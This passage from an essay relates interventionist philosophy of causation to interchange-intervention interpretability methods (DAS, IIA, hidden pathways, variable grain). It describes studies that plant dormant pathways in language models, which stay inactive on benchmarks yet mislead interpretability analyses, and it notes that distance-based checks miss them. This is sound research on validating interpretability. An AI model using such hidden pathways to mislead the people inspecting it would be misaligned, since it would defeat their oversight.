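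An experimenter can avoid choosing one radius by reporting how often the answer stays the same at each level of noise. This is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict, but adding noise still differs from changing the realizer. If a network's activations vary in only 10 of 1,000 directions, noise spread evenly over all 1,000 has on average 99% of its squared length outside those 10, so the test mostly covers variation that never occurs on any input. Noise can also move an activation into another class, or to a place where the alignment map gives it no value.

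### Combinations that no input produces

A swap always puts a reachable activation at the site but leaves the rest of the network as the base input set it, and this combination may never occur in an ordinary run. In the equality network it can occur, because the site depends only on the first pair. A swap there gives the same state, from the site onward, as an ordinary run on the source's first pair and the base's second pair. The network also gets the input (200, 0, 1, 0) wrong without an intervention, so the failure at a gap of 200 is not an artifact of swapping.

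In most networks the site and its surroundings depend on some of the same inputs, and hybrid states are hard to avoid. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disk of radius 1 around (0, 0), and the site is the first coordinate. The source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1). Swapping the source's first coordinate into the base produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disk. The class never contains this activation, even though source and base have the same high-level value. They extend the proof to other shapes, showing that some swap will leave the region unless the region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

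They also found that three common methods, including the version of DAS that Wu and colleagues applied to Alpaca, produced such divergence in practice. The altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural activations differ from each other.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) distinguishes two formal relations. In its version of constructive abstraction, the network and the high-level model must agree whatever values the experimenter gives the site. The weaker relation, interchange abstraction, requires agreement only for activations that the network itself produces on some input. Lorenz and Tull introduce it because researchers may be unable to check anything more. With inputs of 0 and 1, the equality network satisfies interchange abstraction, but it fails constructive abstraction over real-valued activations because the experimenter may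 set the site to (200, 0).

The restriction applies to each site separately. If an experimenter swaps two variables at once, interchange abstraction lets each site take its activation from a different input. It therefore excludes (1, 1) at the first pair's site but still covers combinations of activations across sites that never occur together in a single run.

### Hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues show that networks may not process hybrid states in the usual way, which makes these states matter more. They define a hidden pathway as a part of a network that is inactive on natural activations but becomes active, and affects the output, under an intervention.

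Grant and colleagues give the example of a circuit that receives four numbers. One of its units adds the first two, subtracts the last two and applies ReLU. This unit is 0 for both natural class-A activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and for class B. Grant and colleagues activate it by adding the difference between the class averages to a class-B activation. A plain swap can also activate it. Replacing the second number in the first class-A activation with the second number from the other gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which sets the unit to 1. The circuit still answers "A", so this same-value swap passes, but half of the final score now comes from a unit that is never active when the circuit runs normally.

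The effect of a hidden pathway may also depend on the rest of the input. In an extended version of the circuit, one altered activation gives the answer "A" when a separate context value is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. With natural activations, the circuit answers "C" only when the context value is above 1.25. An experimenter who tried only values below 0.75 would conclude that the alteration was harmless. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant change and point out that nobody can test every context.

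In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, with 124 million to about 7 billion parameters, to test how easily interventions use them. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models answered as before. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions and switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

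In one task, a model had to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range. In 81–100% of the successful DAS interventions, the pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. DAS searches for directions that give the predicted output, so it can find directions that work through a pathway ordinary inputs never use.

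This shows that the method is vulnerable, but not that ordinary models contain many such pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units leaving their normal range. The figure was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the real signal. Their check can also miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

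Distance from natural activations was a poor sign that a success had used a planted pathway. In the pronoun task, these successes were farther from the nearest natural activation than genuine successes in only 21–46% of comparisons, depending on the model and the kind of pathway, which is worse than guessing. So choosing sources that keep the activation close to natural ones would not by itself prevent this problem.

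Liu and Chen did better by rerunning each intervention with later units held within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. When the planted pathway pushed units out of range, this measure was higher for a wrong-mechanism success than for a genuine one 82–100% of the time. When every unit stayed in range, it was higher only 39–70% of the time in the three larger models.

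A failure after swapping in a distant member of a class may also be harder to attribute to the realizer alone. Liu and Chen cite a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that the measured effect of a swap includes interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations.

### Should hybrid states count?

The main argument for counting combinations of values that never occur naturally as lower-level variations is that an intervention is supposed to break ordinary correlations. Grant and colleagues describe a network with two internal variables. The second affects the output only through its sign, but its size rises and falls with the first variable. Replacing the second variable's value with one that has the same sign but a different size creates a pair of values that never occurs naturally, and the output stays the same.

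Grant and colleagues' formal requirement for the second variable amounts to constancy, since the output must be the same whenever two activations have the same sign. But in normal runs, the second variable's size changes only when the first variable changes too, so observation can't show which of them changed the output. The experimenter has to change the second variable's size while holding the first fixed. Grant and colleagues accept this, and say that one might even want to leave the natural distribution to test whether a direction has no effect.

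Woodward's definition supports counting hybrids as well. His interventions change a variable independently of its usual causes, and his complete condition does not exclude a state just because it never arises on its own.

The case against is that a failure can have more than one explanation. Suppose the monkey's brain contained the firing pattern N12 instead of N11, while every other neuron stayed as it was with N11. If the reach failed, the cause might be the difference between the patterns, or N12 might need the activity in other neurons that normally comes with it. Rellihan's objection about putting a cyborg's pain state into a human raises the same difficulty. The same-value swap that failed in the small network for "and" was such a case, since it created a pair of activations that no input produces.

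Woodward's weaker forms of irrelevance let us set such failures aside, because a hybrid that no input produces never occurs without an intervention. Under List and Menzies' definition, whether the failures count depends on the similarity relation. A hybrid won't be among the closest alternatives if a mismatch between the site and its surroundings makes a world remote, but it may be if only the size of the change at the site matters.

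It is sensible to count hybrids but treat passes and failures differently. A passed same-value swap is good evidence that the realizers are interchangeable, because the answer stayed the same even in an unusual combination, though a hidden pathway could occasionally produce the right answer by accident. A failure needs a second check. If some ordinary input combines the new realizer with similar surroundings and the answer changes there too, the realizer matters when the network runs normally.

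Grant and colleagues instead try to reduce divergence while searching for the site, by penalizing altered activations that are far from the average of natural activations with the intended high-level values. On the Alpaca task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. A later version applies the penalty only to the swapped directions. On a small artificial task, it reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%.

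That version has a drawback as a test of constancy because it favors directions in which members of a class lie close to their average, and so differ little from one another. Same-value swaps at such a site change the activation only slightly, so a network can pass them even if larger differences between realizers would matter.

### Scarlet and cyan

Restricting a test to natural activations still leaves open which inputs to include. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) illustrates the risk of including too few, with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet target and not at a cyan one, so each value of the cause goes with a different effect. This variable satisfies Woodward's 2010 condition (P) as well as one with the values red and not-red.

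Franklin-Hall can construct such a variable for any effect that depends on something we could change. We describe the actual cause in as much detail as we like and pair it with one other detailed state that would have changed the effect. For instance, if a pigeon pecks whenever a weight of at least 20 grams is on its back, "30 grams or 10 grams" and "at least 20 grams or less than 20 grams" both satisfy (P).

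A set of test inputs can have the same defect. Suppose we train one network to respond to any red target and another to respond only to scarlet, but test both with a single shade of scarlet and a single shade of cyan. Each class then has only one realizer, so every same-value swap replaces an activation with itself, and both networks can get a perfect score for the variable "red". Testing the equality network with the inputs 0 and 1 causes a similar problem, because the two realizers of "different" both have a gap of 1.

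Woodward answers Franklin-Hall with (P*), under which the claim about scarlet and cyan is true but inferior to the one about red, because it omits the other colors. The distinction between omission and falsity also applies to a narrow set of inputs. It is true that when the only gaps are 0 and 1, the equality network's answer depends on which of the two each gap is, and this claim merely omits other gaps. But if a researcher describes the variable as "the two numbers are equal" and means it for all real numbers, the claim also covers a gap of 200, which was not tested and for which the claim is false.

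Franklin-Hall considers requiring a variable's values to exhaust all the ways the effect or its absence might come about, but this doesn't solve the problem either. It favors red over scarlet, but it favors an even broader variable over red, because a pigeon may also peck if someone gives it food, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its cerebellum. The most exhaustive variable would combine all of these with redness into a single cause, which scientists would not accept as an explanation of the peck.

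Testing a network on every possible activation would similarly include states that only an experimenter could create, like the pigeon's stimulated cerebellum. Researchers can instead state which inputs the claim covers and sample widely from them. In Llama's month questions, for example, sums of 6, 18 and 30 all stand for June, but offsets of up to twelve months never produce 30, so swaps limited to those offsets can't show whether 30 has the same effect as 6 and 18.

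## What does an accuracy score say about insensitivity?

Researchers usually summarize the swaps as IIA, the share that gave the predicted output, however widely they sample their inputs. The philosophical conditions concern some, almost all, or all of the alternative realizers, and an average doesn't correspond directly to any of these.

### Some, all and almost all

Suppose we swap other activations from the same class into one base. One success satisfies List and Menzies' "some" condition if it comes from one of the closest alternatives to the actual realizer. A single failure refutes Woodward's "all" condition, and establishing that condition requires testing every realizer, including those of the other high-level values. His weaker "almost all" condition allows failures from a few rare realizers.

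Each condition applies to one base at a time, but IIA averages over many bases. Suppose we test 100 bases with ten same-value swaps each, and all ten alternatives are equally close to the actual realizer. Suppose also that 900 of the 1,000 swaps succeed.

| How the 100 failures are spread | Bases where some swap succeeds | Bases where all swaps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One at every base | 100 | 0 |
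| Ten at each of ten bases | 90 | 90 |

The average accuracy is 90% in both rows. In the first row, List and Menzies would call the relation insensitive at every base, while Woodward's complete condition holds at none. In the second row, both conditions hold at 90 bases and both fail at the other ten.

### How a high score can hide failures

Most published scores also include different-value swaps. Let p be the share of same-value swaps, s the success rate on them and d the success rate on different-value swaps. Then

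IIA = ps + (1 − p)d.

Since d can't be more than 1,

s ≥ (IIA − (1 − p))/p.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 swaps are same-value swaps and IIA is 95%, so 50 swaps fail. If all 50 are same-value swaps, only half of the same-value swaps succeed. The table gives the lowest possible success rate on same-value swaps for other combinations.

| Share of same-value swaps | IIA of 90% | IIA of 95% | IIA of 99% |
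|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 25% | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 89% | 94% | 99% |

The bound is informative only if IIA is above 1 − p. Otherwise there are at least as many failures as same-value swaps, so every same-value swap could have failed. When p is 10%, IIA must be at least 99.9% to guarantee a 99% success rate on same-value swaps.

A researcher can easily get shares this low by accident. If a variable has ten equally common values and the researcher pairs inputs at random, one pair in ten has the same value. In the adding network, the first sum has 19 values, some more common than others, and 6.7% of random pairs have the same first sum. IIA could then reach 93.3% even if every same-value swap failed.

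The true failure rate on same-value swaps can be much lower than the bound allows. In the equality experiment by Chang and colleagues, DAS failed on 131 of 40,000 swaps on the two variables, and half of the 40,000 were same-value swaps. The total alone implies a same-value success rate of at least 99.3%. The actual rate, when same-value swaps were scored separately, was 99.985%, because nearly all the failures were on different-value swaps.

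Separate scores can still be misleading if many same-value swaps replace an activation with an identical one. In the extreme case, where the base and source are always the same input, Geiger and colleagues note that IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy. In the hand-built equality network, 75% of same-value swaps leave the activation unchanged. If another network had the same proportion and scored 95% on same-value swaps, it could have succeeded on as few as 80% of the swaps that changed the activation.

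### Averages and worst cases

An alternative to averaging is to report the worst error. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) compares the same two high-level states as constructive abstraction. One is obtained by intervening on the low-level model and translating the result, and the other by translating the intervention and carrying it out in the high-level model. Constructive abstraction requires these states to be equal, but *Approximate Causal Abstraction* measures the distance between them and takes the largest distance over every allowed intervention and every background context.

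If the largest distance is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α, and if the largest distance is 0, the abstraction is exact. Beckers and colleagues think that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, so they want to measure the error.

A bound of α on the worst error also limits how much the realizer can matter. If two activations have the same high-level value, the high-level model predicts the same result for both. Each actual result is within α of that prediction, so the two results differ by at most 2α. An average gives no such guarantee for individual realizers.

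Geiger and colleagues' general definition of approximate abstraction allows for both approaches. It leaves open how to measure the similarity of two states, how likely each intervention is, and which statistic summarizes the results. For IIA, the similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean.

They give an example in which a detailed model adds whole numbers and a coarse one adds only multiples of 10. The coarse model rounds both numbers down before adding them, so its answer is either 0 or 10 below the detailed model's rounded-down sum, with a mean error of 4.5. The error depends on the realizer. Both 21 and 28 count as 20, so the coarse model gives 50 when 35 is added to either, but the detailed sums are 56 and 63, which round down to 50 and 60.

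For yes-or-no answers, a worst-case measure does not distinguish one failure in a billion swaps from failure on every swap. Beckers and colleagues also define measures between the two extremes. When contexts have probabilities, we can take the worst intervention and either average its error over contexts or compute the probability that its error exceeds some threshold. We can also assign probabilities to the different low-level ways of carrying out one high-level intervention, and average over those too.

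The hand-built equality network shows how much the choice matters. Suppose its inputs are random whole numbers from 0 to 200, and we swap activations into the first pair's site. The network fails only if one gap is 200 and the other is 1.

| What we measure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Average over all swaps | About 0.0001% |
| Worst high-level value, averaged over realizers and bases | About 0.0001% |
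| Worst realizer, averaged over bases | About 1% |
| Worst realizer in its worst base | 100% |

The worst realizer is a gap of 200. It fails whenever the base's second gap is 1, which is true of 400 of the 40,401 possible second pairs, and its failure rate is about 10,000 times the average. Averaging over realizers hides this failure, so a claim about insensitivity should be based on the worst realizer unless we are willing to ignore rare ones.

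### Rare in the sample and rare in use

Beckers and colleagues argue that we can ignore some rare boundary cases, because excluding them is often the whole point of an abstraction. For example, we apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. Similarly, when we set a room to 70°F, we don't consider heating one corner enormously and freezing the rest so that the average comes out right. A heater with a fan will almost certainly spread the heat fairly evenly, so we know which realizers to expect.

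Woodward also allows exceptions, but those in his gas example have zero probability, whereas an interchange intervention accuracy of 95% means that one swap in twenty fails.

Failures can also be rare among the sampled swaps without being rare in Woodward's sense, which depends partly on how often the exceptional states occur in nature. For a network, that presumably means how often they occur in use. Researchers often generate their inputs from templates, and the states may occur at quite different frequencies in those inputs than in use. If people used the equality network mainly to compare pairs with gaps of 200 and 1, it would usually be wrong, however rare that combination is among random whole numbers.

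Pairing bases and sources at random changes the frequencies again. In the small network for "and", one of the 16 swaps at the first hidden unit (about 6%) combines activations of 0.45 and 0.55, which never occur together in an ordinary run. Conversely, features that nearly always occur together in real inputs may rarely do so when the researcher draws them from separate inputs.

Whether we can ignore a rare failure also depends on what we want the high-level model for. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety might require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some inputs, while errors on others matter less. And if someone is looking for inputs that make the network fail, the rarity of those inputs in ordinary use offers little protection.

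### Putting a guarantee on the average

Even the average score is only an estimate, because researchers rarely run every swap. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides statistical guarantees for such scores. The researcher states the distributions of inputs and interventions and the score to be averaged, and the method gives an interval for the true average.

With a fixed number of swaps, n, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of

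estimate ± √(ln 40 / 2n).

For 1,000 swaps, the margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points either way. That margin assumes the researcher chose the number of swaps in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good will get high scores too often. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

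One way to build these intervals is to imagine a gambler betting against each candidate value for the true average. If a candidate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so we can reject any candidate against which the gambler does so. The intervals shrink quickly when the scores vary little, and in Asiaee's experiments they reduced the number of swaps needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

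The main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, trained to recognize handwritten digits. The high-level models were compressed versions of the network that kept only some of the second layer's units. For each trial, Asiaee drew two images, swapped a random selection of corresponding units in both models, and checked whether the models still gave the same answer. One compression method kept the 256 units whose activations varied most.

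| Chance of swapping each unit | Estimated agreement | Swaps needed to establish at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0% | 64 with betting, 1,141 with a Hoeffding-based sequence |
| 50% | 68.9% | Not established |

Both rows use the same two models and differ only in the severity of the intervention. The guarantee applies to the average under the stated distribution, so a researcher can truthfully certify a very high score by choosing mild interventions.

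Asiaee also tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Restoring the original activations of 13 attention heads in a corrupted prompt recovered an estimated 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name. Asiaee needed 357 trials to establish that the true average was at least 95%. Each trial's score is capped at 100%, so an intervention that overshoots the original preference counts as a perfect recovery.

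Such guarantees don't remove the dilution problem. If 10% of swaps are same-value swaps, an IIA guaranteed to be at least 95% ensures only that at least half of them succeed. Applying the same method to same-value swaps alone fixes this.

Random sampling also cannot establish that all realizers are interchangeable. If 1,000 random swaps all succeed, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. We would need about three million successful swaps, with no failures, to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, like the equality network's, with the same confidence.

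Searching for failures is a better way to test a claim about all realizers, because one failure is enough to refute it. Asiaee's method lets researchers sample suspected failures more heavily and then reweight the results so that they still estimate the original average. In a small comparison, this didn't speed up the estimation. Plain random sampling had the lowest median number of swaps, both for showing that a score was low and for showing that it was high. But a researcher who only wants a counterexample doesn't need to estimate the average.

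Asiaee recommends stating both distributions, reporting an interval, and correcting for having tried many components. A study that wants to draw conclusions about insensitivity should also report:

- separate scores for same-value and different-value swaps, with the number of each, leaving out swaps that don't change the activation
- how often different sources with the same value give the same output in the same base, including values other than the base's own
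- the lowest scores for individual bases and individual realizers, with enough swaps for each to make them meaningful
- whether the researchers chose the site or the inputs using the same swaps that they report.

### Keeping only the inputs that work

When a score is mediocre, researchers can ask whether the high-level model is right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) turn the 2021 search for interchangeable inputs into a way to check this. They still connect two inputs if the swap succeeds in both directions, but they accept a set of inputs as a bucket if at least 98% of its pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong in the bucket.

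The classifier is important because it tests whether the bucket reflects a general difference between inputs or only the results for that sample. The 98% threshold stops a few stray failures from breaking up a large bucket, but it also weakens "all" to "almost all". A bucket of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so 99 of them may fail. All 99 failures could involve the same input, which would then not be interchangeable with any other input in the bucket.

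Li and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate formulas of the form "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true or false. They chose the truth of the whole formula as the high-level variable and found a site with an IIA of about 78%. In the bucket, "A and B" was mostly false, and whenever it is false, the formula is true exactly when C is true. They concluded that the site tracked only C.

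The score fits this explanation. If A, B and C are each true half the time and the site carries only C, the expected IIA is 81% overall, 91% on same-value swaps and 70% on different-value swaps. The value "true" has two kinds of realizer at such a site, because the formula can be true whether C is true or false. When swapped into a base where "A and B" is false, a realizer with C true produces the answer "true", and one with C false produces "false".

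Restricting the inputs to the bucket removes the realizers with C false. Those that remain are interchangeable because "the formula is true" and "C is true" mean the same thing for those inputs. The restriction therefore shows that the site carries a different variable, not that the original variable is realization-insensitive. Li and colleagues use the result this way, adding "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable and repeating the procedure until they recover the whole formula.

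The remaining inputs, where "A and B" is true, also have a high IIA among themselves, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the formula is true for all of them. Every swap is therefore a same-value swap, and a site that carries only C can't change the answer.

The same problem affects an experiment on facts about cities. Li and colleagues looked for a site in Llama-3.1-8B that carries the language people speak in a city. They used a version of DAS designed to leave other facts, such as the country, unchanged, but IIA was only 14.3%. The method then found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%.

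But within a single language, every swap is a same-value swap, so a site with no effect would pass them all. The 2021 search required at least one swap that should change the answer, so it would have rejected a group like this. Li and colleagues conclude that the site doesn't represent language in general.

Their experiment with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct is the best argument for restricting a claim. Each prompt listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who filled a particular container. The high-level variable was the position of the relevant statement in the list. Among 512 correctly answered prompts, interchange interventions worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs, but the bucket contained mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one.

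A simple rule that selected those four positions gave an IIA of 90% on new prompts. A classifier using features of the model's internal activity reached 98%. Unlike the single-language buckets, this bucket contains several values of the variable, so swaps between them can show that the site matters. If the four positions are equally common, a quarter of random pairs have the same value, and an IIA of 90% guarantees success on at least 60% of those pairs.

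The position-based rule also makes the restricted claim easy to state and test on new prompts. With the more accurate classifier, we have to inspect the network's activity to tell whether the claim covers a given prompt.

Unlike the original claim, a claim about these four positions could satisfy Woodward's weaker condition, which requires irrelevance only within a large range that includes the most likely states. But if questions about all ten positions are equally common, this range leaves out 60% of the questions, far too many to count as rare exceptions.

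## Does passing the test show that the high-level variable has the right grain?

Swaps can show that a variable isn't detailed enough, but a variable can pass every swap and still be more detailed than it needs to be. Philosophers call a variable's level of detail its grain. For a pigeon that pecks at any red target, "red" has the right grain, "scarlet" is too fine and "colored" is too coarse.

### Finer divisions also pass

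Suppose the inputs to the hand-built equality network are whole numbers from 0 to 199. The first pair's site can then hold 399 different activations: (0, 0), plus each gap from 1 to 199 in either of the two units. The variable "same or different" groups these activations into two classes and passes the test on every swap.

Suppose a researcher proposes that the site carries the size of the gap, a variable with 200 values. Two activations with the same gap were already in the same class under the old variable, so they give the same answer with every base input, and the new variable also passes the test.

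In any network, if a division of activations into classes satisfies constancy, the finer division we get by splitting some of the classes does too, because any two activations that share a class after the split also shared one before. The high-level model can make the same prediction for each part of a split class that it made for the whole class, so an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% stays at 100%.

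In the extreme case, every activation is its own class. The high-level model is then a table of the network's output for each combination of base and activation, so it can't make a wrong prediction. The last clause of conditional irrelevance also holds trivially, as it does for any class with a single realizer.

Merging classes is riskier, because the merged variable fails the test if any two merged activations give different outputs for some base input. A pass therefore shows that the variable has enough detail, but it may have far too much.

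When Feucht and colleagues swapped the resulting month in Llama, accuracy reached 100%. A variable that recorded the sum instead would have scored the same on those swaps, because it predicts March whether the sum is 3 or 15. The two variables predict different results only on the addition prompts, where those sums lead to different answers.

### The coarsest division that passes

We can also work out the least detailed variable that would pass. Make a table with a row for each activation and a column for each base, and fill in the network's outputs. Then group the activations whose rows are identical. In symbols, h and h′ belong together if and only if

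f_b(h) = f_b(h′) for every base b.

This division satisfies constancy by construction, and it is the coarsest one that does. In any other division that satisfies constancy, all the activations in a class have identical rows, so the whole class lies inside one of our groups. Any such division is therefore a finer version of this one.

For inputs of 0 and 1, the equality network has only two different rows, which correspond to "same" and "different". The table shows its answers when the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 200. "Yes" means the network classifies the two pairs as standing in the same relation.

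| First gap | Second gap 0 | Second gap 1 | Second gap 2 to 199 | Second gap 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 to 199 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All four rows are different, so the coarsest variable that passes has four values. Nobody would have proposed this variable in advance, but any coarser variable misdescribes the site. For example, "same or different" is too coarse because it merges the last three rows.

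We can use the same idea to check whether a high-level variable is too detailed. Two of its values are redundant if the high-level model predicts the same output for both on every base input. Once the high-level model has passed every swap, we can find redundant values by examining it, without running the network again.

The construction relies on exact agreement. Suppose we instead let activations share a class if their raw outputs never differ by more than 0.01. When the second gap is 0, first gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give raw outputs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. We can put 1 with 2, or 2 with 3, but not all three together, because the outputs for 1 and 3 differ by 0.02. Neither grouping is a finer version of the other, so there is no single coarsest division.

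Woodward notes that Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona have developed ideas like conditional irrelevance in more formal detail. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2015), they ask which features of an image cause some behavior, such as the firing of a neuron. They put two images in the same class if presenting either one in an experiment would make the behavior equally likely. They call this division the causal partition, and its classes are the values of the high-level cause.

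They contrast the causal partition with the observational partition, which groups images that predict the behavior equally well. In one of their examples, horizontal bars in an image affect the behavior, while vertical bars only predict it, because a hidden factor influences both the vertical bars and the behavior. The observational partition separates images with and without vertical bars, but the causal partition doesn't. Like the observational partition, a probe can pick up features that predict the behavior without affecting it.

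The causal partition differs slightly from our coarsest division because it compares probabilities, while we compare outputs in each base. In the equality network with inputs of 0 and 1, the second pair's numbers are equal in half of the bases, so the answer is "yes" half the time whether the first pair is "same" or "different". If we average over the bases, all three activations have the same probability of "yes" and end up in one class, as if the site had no effect.

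### One site, two effects

The coarsest division also depends on which effect we measure. When the second gap is 0, the equality network's raw output is 0.01 for a first gap of 1 and 0.05 for a first gap of 5. Both outputs are positive, so the decision is the same. The two activations can therefore share a class if we score the decision, but not if we score the raw output.

With whole numbers from 0 to 199, the coarsest division has 2 classes if the effect is the decision and 200 if it is the raw output. "Same or different" therefore has the right grain for the decision but is much too coarse for the raw output. This is partly why Woodward's rule for comparing explanations, (P*), applies only to an effect specified in advance.

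In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock describes a 32-pound picture that falls off a hook that can hold 20 pounds. To explain the fall, we only need to know that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. In his reply, Woodward adds a second effect, whether he can lift the picture. He may not be able to lift more than 50 pounds. The coarsest variable that covers both effects has three values: up to 20 pounds, from 20 to 50, and over 50. Each further effect may require dividing the variable again.

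Hitchcock would rather use the weight itself, because a variable made for one effect is ad hoc, while the weight also affects the cost of shipping the picture and which hook to buy next. Woodward agrees that several effects can give us reason to use finer variables, but points out that some families of variables, such as the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas, share a grain. He suggests we should probably apply proportionality to groups of variables, not to one cause and one effect at a time.

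Researchers who want to use the same high-level variable to describe a network's behavior on many tasks face Hitchcock's problem. A grain that is right for one task may be too coarse for another, just as the month became too coarse once the base inputs included additions.

### Top answers and full distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but IIA is usually calculated from only the most probable answer. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, measured how much this leaves out by giving Gemma-2-2B four-option science questions and recording how it divided its probability among the option labels. The top label received an average of 78% on questions the model answered correctly, and more than 90% on only 28.7% of all the questions.

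Two questions whose correct answer is listed second may lead the model to choose the same option with very different confidence. Their activations could be interchangeable if we score only the top answer, but not if we score the whole distribution over answers.

The choice of effect also influences which subspace a search finds. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace to reproduce the source's full distribution after a swap, and another to reproduce only its top answer. On 589 pairs of new questions, the average KL divergence from the source's distribution (zero for a perfect match) was 0.020 for the first subspace and 0.117 for the second.

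In an experiment on addition, they also scored the same kind of swap in two ways. The high-level variable was whether the units digits produce a carry. For 47 + 28, the answer is 75 with the carry and 65 without it. When they checked only which of these two answers the model preferred after a swap, the score at layer 19 was 71.3%. When they had the model write an answer, the score fell to 46.3%, because the model often wrote another number. This two-valued variable may be adequate for the preference but not for the written number. But these scores don't show how many of the failures depend on the realizer.

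Another of their experiments tested more directly whether a variable needs a finer division. The variable was the position of the correct option in a simpler multiple-choice task, and the researchers changed the option labels from letters to digits. When they inserted activations from questions with digit labels into questions with letter labels, the answer moved to the intended position in 92–96% of pairs. For bases with letter labels, then, a variable that also recorded the type of label would add little. Bases with digit labels followed the source in only 45–49% of pairs, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly, so it doesn't seem to rely on this subspace alone for those questions.

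Muratore and Mathis also make the broader criticism that IIA uses only the high-level model's output, not its variables, its causal graph or the steps by which it reaches an answer. For multiple choice, they replaced the usual high-level model with a list of the possible labels and a rule that a swap should carry over the source's position, which they read from the network's own answer. With the same amount of data and training, the resulting subspaces scored about as well as those that DAS found using the full high-level model.

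This criticism is correct about IIA. Two high-level models that make the same predictions get the same IIA, even if one uses a variable with 2 values and the other uses one with 200. The criticism applies less to constructive abstraction, which compares complete high-level states, including any variables between the site and the output. But constructive abstraction doesn't penalize extra detail either, since every network is trivially a constructive abstraction of itself.

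### Is too much detail a defect?

Yablo, List and Menzies all count an overly specific cause as defective. If the first gap is 5 and the network decides that the relations differ, they would say that the decision depends on there being a gap, not on its being exactly 5. Woodward's 2010 condition (P) had a similar consequence. Franklin-Hall reads the condition as requiring a one-to-one relationship between the values of the cause and those of the effect.

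Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected to this kind of requirement in 2012. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, the exact value is more specific than necessary, since 22 would also have made Y 6. But it seems absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6, and saying that X was "3 or 22" doesn't seem more illuminating.

The equality network has the same pattern. When the second gap is 1, first gaps of 0 and 200 both give a raw output of 0.01, while whole-number gaps between them give 0. "The gap was 0 or 200" would be a strange explanation of an output of 0.01. The coarsest division keeps these two gaps separate, because they give outputs of 0 and 2 when the second gap is 0. Requiring activations to agree in every base prevents many accidental merges like this one, though two unrelated activations could still happen to agree in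 every base.

Woodward accepted the objection and dropped the one-to-one requirement, so (P*) permits the coarser variable without requiring it. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, is not entirely convinced this was necessary. We can reject "3 or 22" and still think "red" explains the pecking better than a variable with a value for every shade, because "red" describes the same dependence more economically.

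Rubenstein's survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that without the requirement, Woodward can no longer use proportionality to show that higher-level explanations are better than fundamental physical ones. The most detailed physical explanation would do best on the new standard. Woodward's answer is that nobody can produce it.

That answer isn't available for neural networks, because researchers can record every activation and compute its effects. Under (P*), a complete table of activations is therefore as good as the coarsest division, and any reason to prefer the coarser variable has to come from outside (P*). One such reason is that a rule like "the gap is greater than 0" lets researchers make predictions about activations that nobody has tested, while a table covers only those in it.

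### Lumping causes together

If less detail is better, it isn't obvious when to stop removing it. Franklin-Hall's variable that combines red targets with feeding and tickling is more exhaustive than "red". Franklin-Hall thinks the problem is general, because nearly every event could have happened in several ways. For example, either a bat or dynamite could break a vase. An explanation that lumps all the possible causes together leaves out too much about what actually happened.

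Woodward replies that the target's color and the tickling are separate variables, because an experimenter can set each one independently. A blindfold would stop red targets, but not tickling, from causing pecks. A causal graph can represent this with a separate arrow for each cause, but not with one lumped variable. The lumped variable therefore omits some of what the pecking depends on, and (P*) counts against it.

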